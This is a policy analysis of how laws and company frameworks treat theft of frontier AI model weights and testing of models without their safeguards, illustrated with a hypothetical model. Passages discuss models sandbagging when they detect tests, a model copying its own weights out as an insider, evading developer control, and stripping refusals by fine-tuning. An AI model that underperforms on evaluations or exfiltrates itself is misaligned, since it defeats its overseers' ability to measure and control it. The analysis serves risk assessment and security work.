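The phrase "unreleased model weights" is also a little ambiguous. It could mean the weights of a model that the developer hasn't yet released, in which case the duty would lapse when the model went on sale. It could also mean weights that the developer hasn't published, which would cover a closed model for as long as it stayed closed. The second reading is much more sensible, because the weights are still worth stealing after launch and the law has a separate word, "deploy", for making a model available to customers.

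The California law also doesn't set a level of protection or a limit on risk. In its findings, the legislature says it intends "to create more transparency" (text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025). A developer that disclosed mediocre security in its framework would probably comply, provided that the framework was accurate and the developer followed it. The developer would then have to face the reactions of customers, journalists and insurers who read it.

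SB 53 expressly requires a security plan but not a theft scenario. Arguably, the risk assessment should include theft anyway, based on a definition that Illinois has since copied.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is weaker than the version the legislature first passed. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the earlier version as requiring reasonable safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and safeguards, and directing companies to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The group, which campaigns for AI regulation, preferred that version to California's law because it would have given the public some recourse against a company whose precautions were poor.

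A ban on unreasonable risk would have required someone to decide whether releasing Alder, which is safe enough behind its filters but not outside them, was unreasonable given that its weights could be stolen. The developer could have replied that a theft isn't a release. A court might then have had to decide how much of the risk from stolen copies to count, and the answer would have applied to every closed model on sale in New York.

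New York later amended its RAISE Act through S.8828, bringing it close to California's SB 53. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds the definitions, requirements and enforcement mechanisms of the California, New York and Illinois laws nearly identical, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard. If the laws are that similar, an assessor should read the amended RAISE Act like SB 53, which requires developers to publish how they secure the weights but leaves open whether the risk assessment must mention theft.

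### Illinois's SB 315

Illinois was the third state to pass such a law. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor start in 2028. The provisions below come from the Senate's engrossed version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so the wording of the final act may differ in places.

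The ten items in the Illinois framework are almost the same as California's, including the one on unreleased weights. None of them mentions testing a model without its safeguards. But the developer has to define thresholds for "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", assess its models against them, and then apply mitigations based on the results. That order suggests that the developer should measure what a model can do before taking its filters into account, and that testing Alder only with the filters on would not show whether its capabilities cross a threshold.

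The definition of catastrophic risk makes theft relevant. The definition covers a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one of three ways. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out an attack or crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

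The statutory term "storage" may cover theft of the weights. A model that sits unused on a server can't hurt anyone, so storage can contribute to a disaster only if the model gets out, either because somebody steals or leaks the weights or because the model copies itself. If storage covers these events, the risk assessment has to include them whenever they are foreseeable and material, and the published summary should reflect them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law closely follows the definitions in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, so the same argument should apply in all three states.

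The argument is decent but not decisive. A developer could say that the thief contributed to the disaster and the storage didn't, or that the legislature had already dealt with theft in the item on cybersecurity. It could also say that a small risk isn't "material", since the act doesn't define the word with a number. On Alder's figures, theft adds 2 in 100,000 to the annual risk when the chance of theft is 2%. Auditors might split evenly on whether that is material, but they would find 20 in 100,000 harder to dismiss.

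A developer has to consider the risk that a model will steal its own weights, because evading the developer's control is one of the three listed dangers and the framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer can more easily treat theft by a burglar or a spy as only a cybersecurity matter. This difference is odd, since the stolen copy is equally dangerous in both cases.

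Illinois also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose Alder's developer believes the chance of theft is 20% and publishes a total risk of 1 in 100,000, which covers only the hosted service. Its own estimates imply a total of 21 in 100,000 once theft is included. Publishing the lower figure without saying that it excludes theft looks misleading, even if the risk assessment could lawfully leave theft out. An assessor can avoid the problem by stating in the summary whether the estimate includes stolen copies.

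### What the Illinois auditor would see

The audit is the main thing Illinois adds to the template. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted documents and any other materials reasonably necessary, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no copies.

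This lets an outsider regularly check how the weights are protected. If Alder's framework promises that no employee can copy the weights without a colleague's approval, the auditor can ask to see the controls. The auditor must describe any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied, which depends on what the developer promised. If the framework describes the security measures protecting the weights but doesn't estimate the chance that they fail, the auditor has no estimate to check. The engrossed text also doesn't require the auditor to give an opinion on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer that makes vague promises might therefore get a cleaner report than one that commits to a number.

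The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and may remove whatever would compromise its cybersecurity. The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general also receive the redacted version. The redactions are reasonable, because a public description of how a company guards its weights would help people trying to steal them, but they mean the auditor may be the only outsider who knows how well the weights are protected.

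State officials may not hear about a theft either. The engrossed bill requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but unauthorised access to weights, or their exfiltration, counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A developer that discovered its weights had been copied, but knew of no deaths or injuries, would not have to report the theft under that provision. Signatories of the EU Code must report the exfiltration itself. The difference affects future assessments as well as emergencies, because nobody can estimate how often thieves succeed from a record that leaves out most successful thefts.

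### The federal FRONTIER Act

No federal statute requires these assessments. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary framework for the government to review advanced models before release, according to Mintz's *AI* (2026). The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026.

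The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows much from state law. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes storage, and the developer's framework must cover thresholds, assessments and cybersecurity. It replaces "unreleased" weights with "nonpublic" ones, which removes the doubt about whether models already on sale are covered. It also drops the injury condition, so any exfiltration of a frontier model's weights is a critical safety incident. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the reports would go to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Over time, that office would build up the record of thefts that assessors now lack.

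Unlike the state laws, the bill also sets a test of how much risk is acceptable. Mitigation is adequate if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering "the probability and magnitude" of both. A regulator applying this test would probably have to estimate the chance of theft, rather than ignore theft or assume it, because the definition of the risk includes storage and the test considers probability.

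With a 20% chance of theft, Alder exceeds its developer's own risk limit and stays in-house. Under the bill, benefits count too, so the developer could argue that a model which speeds up drug discovery is worth a risk of 21 in 100,000. Whether that is right depends on how one compares new drugs with a small chance of mass death, and the bill's definition doesn't explain how to do that.

Under the bill, licensed private reviewers, called independent verification organisations, would assess whether mitigation is adequate at the largest developers, those that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Their review would cover the developer's framework, including its protection of the weights. A reviewer could lose its licence if a model it verified turned out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless it had pointed out the problem and the developer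 had failed to fix it, which gives it a reason to examine security closely. Smaller developers above a lower threshold would have an annual compliance audit, much as in Illinois.

Much would depend on the regulations setting minimum requirements for frameworks, which the Under Secretary must issue within 180 days of enactment. These could explicitly require a theft scenario. They could also address a gap in the bill's definition of a "substantial modification", a change in a model's deployment that requires a new risk assessment. The definition gives publishing the weights as an example. It doesn't mention theft, which isn't a change the developer makes but has much the same effect on who can use the model.

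The bill's prospects are uncertain. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that on 17 September Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and that Congress could combine the bill with related ones for a floor vote in December. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Companies preparing for the Illinois audits in 2028 may therefore face different requirements.

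### Britain's two pieces of guidance

Britain has no statute that requires developers to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. It has voluntary guidance on protecting AI systems and separate voluntary guidance on testing safeguards.

The British government published its AI Cyber Security Code of Practice in January 2025. Its thirteen principles apply to AI systems in general, so they cover an online shop's chatbot as well as a frontier model. Under the code, developers should model the threats to their systems, track and protect assets such as models and training data, and limit how much an outsider can learn about a model by sending it large numbers of requests. These measures help to prevent theft, but the code treats a model as something valuable that its owner might lose and doesn't address what a thief could do with it. Alder's developer could therefore follow every principle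 without estimating the harm from a stolen copy.

In February 2025, the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, published principles for evaluating safeguards. Under these principles, a developer first states what its safeguards should prevent and which attackers it has in mind. It then describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and explains why all this is sufficient. The institute doesn't grade how well developers protect their weights, or give a safeguard less credit when the weights are more likely to be stolen.

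A developer can make the link at the first step, though neither British document requires it to. Suppose Alder's developer names only customers of the hosted service as attackers. It may then need only good evidence about its filters and account checks. If it also names a group that wants to steal the weights, it would have to produce evidence about the security of its servers, which the other British document covers.

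### The instruments side by side

In the table, "implied" means the wording supports a requirement without stating it. The last column covers evidence of weight protection, which a developer may have to provide even where the risk assessment can leave out theft.

| Instrument | Binding? | Test without safeguards | Theft scenario | Theft assumption | Who must see the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
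| EU Code | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance with the AI Act | Yes | Implied | No | The AI Office, in the Model Report |
| NIST AI 800-1, first draft (2024) | No | Yes, including what someone with the weights could do | Yes, before development | No | Nobody |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft (2025) | No | Suggested | Yes, if unauthorised access would add significantly to the risk | No | Nobody |
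| California, SB 53 | Yes | Implied | Arguable, from "storage" | No | The public, in outline |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Yes, from January 2027 | Implied | Arguable, as in California | No | The public, in outline |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes, with framework duties from 2028 | Implied | Arguable, from "storage" | No | An independent auditor; the public in outline |
| FRONTIER Act | No, a bill in committee | Implied | Implied by the test of acceptable risk | No | An auditor; for the largest developers, a licensed reviewer too |
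| UK AI Cyber Security Code | No | No | No | No | Nobody |
| AI Security Institute safeguard principles | No | No | Only if the developer names a thief as an attacker | No | Nobody |

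## Testing the model without its safeguards

The EU and American texts all require, suggest or imply a test of the model without its safeguards. An assessor who wants to account for theft needs that test first, because it measures what a stolen model could do. Alder's developer estimated that once thieves have the weights, the yearly chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000. That estimate has to rest on evidence of what Alder can do for someone who has removed its refusals and filters. If the testers miss part of what it can do, the estimate will be too low. With a 2% chance of theft, a true figure of 5 in 1,000 would put Alder's total at 11 in 100,000, just over its developer's limit of 10.

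### What the EU Code asks of testers

Appendix 3 of the EU Code, the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice* (2025), covers these tests in detail. It applies to the full assessment a signatory completes before putting a model on the market. Signatories also run lighter tests at set points during development, which need not follow the appendix. A thief could take the weights at any of those points, so for some months a developer may be guarding a model it has measured only roughly.

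In the full assessment, testers must draw out the model's abilities with techniques that are at least state of the art. The drafters' examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, extra tools and more computing power per question. Testers must at least match the way customers will use the model and the ability of "misuse actors relevant to the systemic risk scenario" to draw out what it can do.

The scenarios a developer writes affect how hard its testers have to try. If Alder's developer writes only about customers of the hosted service, the relevant attacker is someone sending prompts, perhaps a skilled jailbreaker, and testers might match that attacker with a few weeks of prompting. If it also writes a scenario in which a criminal group steals the weights, the attackers can retrain the model, so the testers have to retrain it too. Leaving theft out therefore makes the test easier, though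 the general duty to use state-of-the-art techniques limits how much easier, since it applies whatever the scenarios are. Even so, the AI Office would have a stronger objection to a developer that had only prompted its model if the scenarios included theft.

The person who misuses a stolen model need not be the one who altered it. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and the Chinese developer Z.AI point out in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a professional team can remove the safeguards from a published model and release the altered version for ordinary users to download. A stolen copy could spread the same way. Alder is dangerous because of the help it gives somebody with basic laboratory training, so its testers should ask what such a person could do with a copy that experts had already modified.

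Testers can't do any of this through the public product. Appendix 3.4 gives them access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, as appropriate, to the model's internal signals. They also need enough staff, computing power and time. The appendix describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, though a thief with a copy of the model would have no time limit.

Outside evaluators must also test the model, with adequate access, unless it counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one. A developer that searches properly and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without them, but must treat the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

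Signatories must also attack their own safeguards, and they must test a safeguard more thoroughly the more their decision to proceed depends on it. Alder is acceptable as a hosted service only because of its filters and account checks, so those need thorough testing. If the developer also wants to count safeguards that would remain in a stolen copy, such as refusals or the effects of filtering the training data, it should show that further training wouldn't remove them. Further training probably would remove the refusals.

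### Which version to test

The version that customers use refuses some requests, so testing it can understate what a thief could do with the weights. The usual alternative is a helpful-only version, which either was never trained to refuse or had that training undone. Some developers already have one, as Anthropic does during training, so testing it adds little to the cost.

A helpful-only version is a good stand-in for a stolen model whose thief has only removed the refusals. A thief with money can also train the model on the harmful task, connect it to search engines or specialist software, and run it many times on each problem. Testers who want to know what he could achieve have to do the same, including the extra training.

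There are decent reasons to hesitate before testing a model without its safeguards. The work needs specialists in AI and in fields such as virology, and it leaves the developer with a more dangerous version of the model to guard or delete. It may also overstate the risk, because few thieves could match the developer's own engineers. The result is therefore too high as an estimate of what a typical thief would manage, but the assessor can allow for that later when estimating the harm, which isn't possible for an ability that the tests missed.

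The extra training isn't always worth doing. If the helpful-only Alder already gives real help with a known pathogen, it has crossed that threshold, and further training won't change the finding. Training could still show how much more dangerous a stolen copy might become, or whether Alder is close to the next threshold, such as helping experts design a new weapon. The training matters most when the helpful-only version falls a little short of a threshold, because the developer is then about to claim that a thief would gain nothing dangerous.

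### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI did the fuller test before it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how capable a determined attacker could make the model in biology and cybersecurity, and whether its capabilities would then exceed those of existing models. They left out self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because the model was far from dangerous in that area.

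The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, a way to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who couldn't have built such a model from scratch. OpenAI had in mind people who would download the weights, but the description also fits a well-funded thief. The researchers made a version that no longer refused requests, then used OpenAI's best internal methods to train further versions for biology and for hacking.

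They compared the results with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" level in its risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, so if the altered gpt-oss stayed below o3, it was presumably below High too. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. For the biology comparison they used a helpful-only version of o3, so that refusals wouldn't make gpt-oss look stronger by comparison.

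On the in-house biology tests, the further-trained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It was generally the strongest open model, although on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss.

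The extra training hardly improved the model's cybersecurity skills. Scores on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where a model has to chain many steps, every model scored zero without hints. The other methods the researchers tried added no more than four percentage points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, even with this training.

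The comparison with the open models was uneven because OpenAI didn't give them the same extra training. That probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, so the error was on the cautious side. The comparison with o3 is harder to interpret, because staying below o3 is reassuring only if OpenAI had tested o3 thoroughly before placing it below High. The researchers did not train o3 further for this study. Wallace and colleagues also concede that they may have underestimated what an attacker could achieve, since they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by training the model on the documents OpenAI had filtered out.

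It is unclear whether any developer has since done the same for a closed model. In this study, OpenAI's researchers did part of the test on the closed model o4-mini. They trained it to stop refusing requests, to check whether filtering had weakened gpt-oss in biology (the filtering made no noticeable difference), but they didn't train it further for harmful tasks. A developer may have run the full test on a closed model without publishing the results, which would be understandable, since thieves could use them to judge how useful the weights would be.

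The findings are also more than a year old, and gpt-oss was behind the best closed models when it came out. Anthropic already considers Mythos 5.1 a meaningful help in making known weapons, so the same exercise would start with a much more dangerous model, and the gpt-oss results give little idea of how dangerous it would become.

The EU Code exempts signatories from its weight-protection commitment for any model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download. A developer claiming this exemption should compare the two models with refusals removed from both. If the closed model still refuses requests and users have removed the open model's refusals, the closed model will look weaker than it is, and the developer might fail to protect a model that a thief would want.

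### The reasons developers give

OpenAI said it ran the gpt-oss test because assessing an open release should cover "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model". That reasoning depends only on the malicious party having the weights, so it also applies if the weights are stolen. Theft is only a possibility, whereas publication guarantees access. But in Alder's case, a 2% chance of theft would be a poor reason to skip an expensive test, because theft accounts for two thirds of the total risk by the developer's own figures.

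Concordia AI and Z.AI distinguish more sharply between open and closed models. In their view, a developer can assess a closed model as it intends to run it, with refusals and monitoring in place, but needs to test what a well-resourced actor could get an open model to do by fine-tuning it. They also argue that closed models can tolerate higher risk thresholds because restricted access reduces some of the risk, and they note that this assumes effective internal governance. That argument is weaker if the weights are stolen, because the thief's access is not restricted. Signatories of the EU Code can't rely on their view, because the Code's definition of the model includes versions with few or no safeguards.

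Anthropic used to give theft as an explicit reason for testing models without safeguards. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), testers were to "assume that jailbreaks and model weight theft are possibilities", and therefore to test models without the safety mechanisms that could hide their abilities. They had to measure the model roughly as a thief would find it, but the company could still deploy a dangerous model once it had put the matching safeguards and weight protection in place. The policy treated theft as one reason for this testing and did not assume that the weights would be stolen, although the quoted line is easy to misread that way.

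Under the same policy, testers would at least do basic fine-tuning so that the model followed instructions, used tools and refused less. They would also consider whether a realistic attacker could bring the model to a danger threshold through "widely accessible" improvements, meaning those a moderately resourced group could make without much custom infrastructure or any confidential information. OpenAI simulated a stronger attacker than this when it tested gpt-oss with its own internal methods.

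Anthropic left a safety margin in case someone stole the model in the months after testing and improved it, but admitted that such effects were very hard to estimate. It also committed to repeating full testing, even for an existing model, whenever six months' worth of improvements in elicitation methods had accumulated. This rule makes sense for theft, because a thief can apply later methods to weights already stolen.

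The main text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, has no equivalent of the sentence about assuming theft. Anthropic now says that it can't specify in advance, in great detail, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Theft appears instead in the company's recommendations for the whole industry. These say that when a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make chemical or biological weapons, its developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product "or via theft of model weights". Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but doesn't guarantee it.

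The newer wording is broader in one way, because an argument about theft has to cover both the likelihood of theft and the model's capabilities. But it no longer specifies which version of the model to test. A developer could base its whole argument on security and say little about the model a thief would have. Anthropic does promise to document its capability evaluations in regular Risk Reports and to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, so readers of those reports can check which version it tested.

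The way a developer defines its risk tiers can also determine whether a model's refusals lower its rating. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template based mainly on the EU Code. The template puts a model in the dangerous tier for cyberattacks when "an elicited AI model" can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. A developer that adopts this definition can't place a model below the tier because the model refused to attempt the challenges.

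### How a test can understate the danger

The most basic mistake is to score a refusal as a wrong answer. On a test that asks for long written answers about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored 0.0. After the further training, it scored higher than human experts, who score about 20%. An assessor who saw only the first score might have concluded that the model contained no useful knowledge of the subject.

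This mistake is easy to catch because refusals appear in the transcripts. Testers can count them separately from wrong answers and check whether a low score rises in the helpful-only version. The choice of version matters less where refusals are rare. o3 refused only 0.7% of the time on the hacking tests, so Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary product there. Under the EU Code, test teams need enough engineering support to look for refusals and software bugs that artificially lower scores.

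It is harder to tell when testers have not tried hard enough. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would have. A test that relies on a few plain prompts could therefore make a model look a generation less capable than it is.

Testers can look for untapped ability by adding effort and seeing whether scores rise. In the gpt-oss study, letting the model answer a biology question many times and taking its most common answer made no difference, which suggests that this method could add little. More attempts did help on the hacking puzzles. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. They thought that needing so many attempts would deter an attacker trying to stay hidden on a live system,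 but that a well-resourced attacker could make them while searching open-source code in private. A thief running a stolen model on his own machines would have no developer monitoring or limiting his requests, so an assessor should base the number of attempts on what the thief could afford.

A low score is less reassuring if the model failed for lack of better tools than if it lacked the knowledge, because a thief can wait for the tools to improve. gpt-oss often failed the hacking tests because it managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or gave up on a promising approach. Better tools might fix some of that, and other researchers have had success with more elaborate setups in which the model delegates work to helpers.

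Further training is a strong but perhaps incomplete remedy for all this. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained language models to hide an ability unless the user gave a password, then tried to bring it out without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. Giving the model worked examples in the prompt and writing the start of its answer for it both did fairly well, but altering its internal signals as it ran was ineffective. However, the researchers had hidden the ability themselves, so they knew what to look for, an advantage that testers of a new model lack.

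The main worry in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* is that training meant to reveal a model's abilities may fall short. Testers may have too few examples for the training to work, or the model may do a task best in a way no human would, so that training it to copy human examples holds it back. Some researchers also worry that a model might deliberately interfere with the training.

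Models may also behave differently during tests. The EU Code counts it as deception when a model detects a test and underperforms, and requires signatories to minimise the risk of this. Concordia AI and Z.AI write that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release harder. If Alder performs poorly in the laboratory because it recognises a test, a person using a stolen copy for a real purpose may get its full ability. Removing the refusals wouldn't necessarily solve this problem, which is another reason to train the model further.

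One sign of this behaviour would be that the model does better on everyday work than on tests of the same skill. Another would be a sudden jump in score after too little training to have taught the model anything new. Testers can also look in the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, though this helps only if the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. None of these signs is conclusive. For example, a jump in score might only mean that the model had misunderstood the format of the questions before the training.

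Testers can't prove that they have found everything a model can do, so *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that evaluators should state and defend their assumption that elicitation was adequate. The same applies to the choice of tasks. Most tests use harmless stand-ins, such as finding the error in an ordinary laboratory protocol, and a low score on a stand-in is reassuring only if nobody could do the dangerous task without that skill. For Alder, the developer would have to name the version it tested, the attacker it tried to match, how long its testers trained the model and whether the scores were still rising when they stopped. If they were still rising, the 1 in 1,000 is too low by an unknown amount, and the assessor should say so beside the figure.

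## Choosing which thieves to defend against

The likelihood of theft depends partly on who might attempt it. Protection that defeats a criminal gang may not delay a foreign intelligence service for long, and an employee starts with access that neither has. Measure 6.1, in the safety chapter of the EU *Code of Practice*, requires signatories to state in writing which attackers they are defending against, through a Security Goal that covers "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors".

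That list is a minimum, so Alder's developer must include both gangs and employees in its goal, along with any other kind of attacker it expects. It must also consider what the model can do now and what it is likely to do later. If the developer expects Alder to become much better at hacking within a few months, it should set the goal with those later abilities in mind.

### The attackers the EU Code names

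The glossary describes a non-state external threat as an operation by a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on this one attack. The group already has major hacking infrastructure but no access to the target.

The €1 million covers only the operation itself. A gang may have spent far more over the years on tools that it can reuse against Alder, so the developer shouldn't assume that the ten attackers are starting from nothing.

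The developer has to include attackers stronger than the group in the glossary, such as a gang of thirty with €5 million, only if they are "expected" attackers.

Insider threats are hostile operations by anyone or anything with access to the organisation's sensitive resources. The drafters' examples include senior managers, researchers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get hired, and the model itself, which might copy its own weights out of the organisation. Accidental leaks also count.

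Treating the model as a possible thief links the Security Goal to the capability tests. If the tests show that Alder is good at finding software flaws, the developer has learned something about the threat Alder poses as an insider, as well as about what an outside thief would gain. Some measures that work on people, such as background checks, do not work on a model.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

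Weight protection is usually measured against *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which sorts attackers into five classes by their people, time, money and existing resources. Each of its five security levels corresponds to one class. RAND interviewed about thirty people from government, the security industry and AI companies.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Largest operation in the class | What it demands, in outline |
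|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Ordinary good practice, such as multifactor logins |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Industry best practice throughout, with all weights on monitored servers |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million | Few people with access, and interfaces that make copying hard |
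| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, with critical protections built into hardware |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Weights cut off from outside networks except in production use, and tight limits on suppliers |

Meeting a security level doesn't guarantee protection against its class of attacker. RAND says SL3 "can likely thwart" its class, but only that one "could plausibly" claim SL5 thwarts most of its class. RAND says its lists of measures are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The interviewees largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed deeply about what SL4 and SL5 would require.

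The EU Code's outside attacker nearly matches RAND's third class, with a budget in euros instead of dollars. RAND also puts insiders in that class because defending against them costs about as much, although some of the measures differ. So the two groups the EU Code names correspond roughly to SL3, though the final text no longer requires that level. A signatory may choose other measures, but they must withstand ten professionals with €1 million to meet the minimum.

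The match is weaker for insiders. RAND's examples of insiders are all human, and it assumes they have much less money and expertise than an outside gang. The EU Code has no such limit. Suppose a foreign intelligence service recruits one of Alder's engineers and gives him equipment and training. RAND lists bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate among the ways to steal weights, and it would probably put such a well-supported operation in its fourth or fifth class. Under the EU Code, the engineer is an insider because he has access, whoever is behind him, and Alder must defend against insiders.

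AI may also narrow the gap in capability between gangs and states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, expects AI models to make poorly resourced attackers increasingly capable. If three people with a strong model can do the work of ten professionals, they match the attacker defined in the EU Code, and ten people with the same model exceed it. The €1 million in that definition would buy a stronger attack each year, even if the Code's wording stayed the same.

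### Work on the highest level

RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. It didn't think off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

Since then, researchers have started to work out what SL5 would involve. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for AI data centres, meant to be easy to update and to reduce developers' productivity as little as possible. Nevo has proposed a national sprint to reach SL5.

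RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a site for running finished models. Its designers say it could be built today with proven technology, but it would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Alder's developer could perhaps run a copy for a government this way, but couldn't easily serve the public. The design also doesn't protect a model during training.

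A state might also steal the methods behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies RAND's same five classes to this problem. It notes that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use it, although a thief without them could sell it on. A state is more likely than a gang to have these resources. A gang gets much more from the weights, since RAND considers misuse of a stolen model "eminently feasible" for anyone who can pay to run it.

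### What the developers say

Anthropic has been unusually specific about which thieves it does not defend against. In May 2025 it amended a footnote so that the weight-protection standard it called ASL-3 no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Until then it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The EU Code, published two months later, defines insiders without an exception for sophisticated ones, so a signatory that copied Anthropic's exclusion into its Security Goal would have trouble justifying it.

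Anthropic has since replaced that policy. The industry-wide recommendations in its July 2026 version concern individuals and small teams who might cause a catastrophe with a stolen model, whether or not they stole it themselves. The argument would therefore have to cover weights that a state stole and that then leaked to a small group, but not weights that the state kept to itself.

Developers may also tie protection to a model's abilities instead of to a fixed list of attackers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches the High threshold. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Because an unreleased model can still be stolen, the safeguards at Critical would have to include strong weight protection.

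The critical review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called on the company to state which attackers it did and did not plan to withstand, as Anthropic had, and to have a plan that would at least keep SL5 within reach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* has one section on assessing and mitigating systemic risk and another on security. An assessor should check whether the risk estimate accounts for theft by the attackers that the security section leaves out.

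Google's current framework states its target as a level of protection. On RAND's scale, SL2 doesn't cover insiders or organised criminals, and SL3 doesn't cover the ordinary operations of the leading state hackers. If Google's levels mean the same as RAND's, a reader can infer the excluded attackers from the level alone. But Google can also accept adequate protection below the recommended level, and it would then have to say which attackers that protection is adequate against.

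Because Meta declined to sign the EU Code, it doesn't have to give the AI Office a Security Goal. The Future of Life Institute, which compared the companies' frameworks as they stood in late 2025, describes Meta's method as starting from catastrophic outcomes and working back to the events that could cause them. Meta counts a scenario only if it is plausible, catastrophic, "net new" and irreparable. A scenario in which a state steals a model to do something it could already do would probably fail the "net new" test, even though theft is certainly hard to repair. Meta could therefore exclude that scenario without assessing the state's hacking ability.

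The institute also found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google didn't set out their complete risk models. Outsiders could therefore see some of the attackers a company had excluded but not the reasoning that would justify excluding them.

### Whether states must count

States are probably the most likely thieves with the skill to succeed. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, so a state could try to steal Alder without making it a national priority. Of the 38 attack methods RAND considered, eight were probably beyond gangs and insiders but feasible for states. A developer can meet SL3 without any specific defence against those eight.

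The lack of a publicly confirmed theft is weak evidence that states aren't trying, so it is a poor reason for a developer to exclude them from its risk assessment. Many national security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

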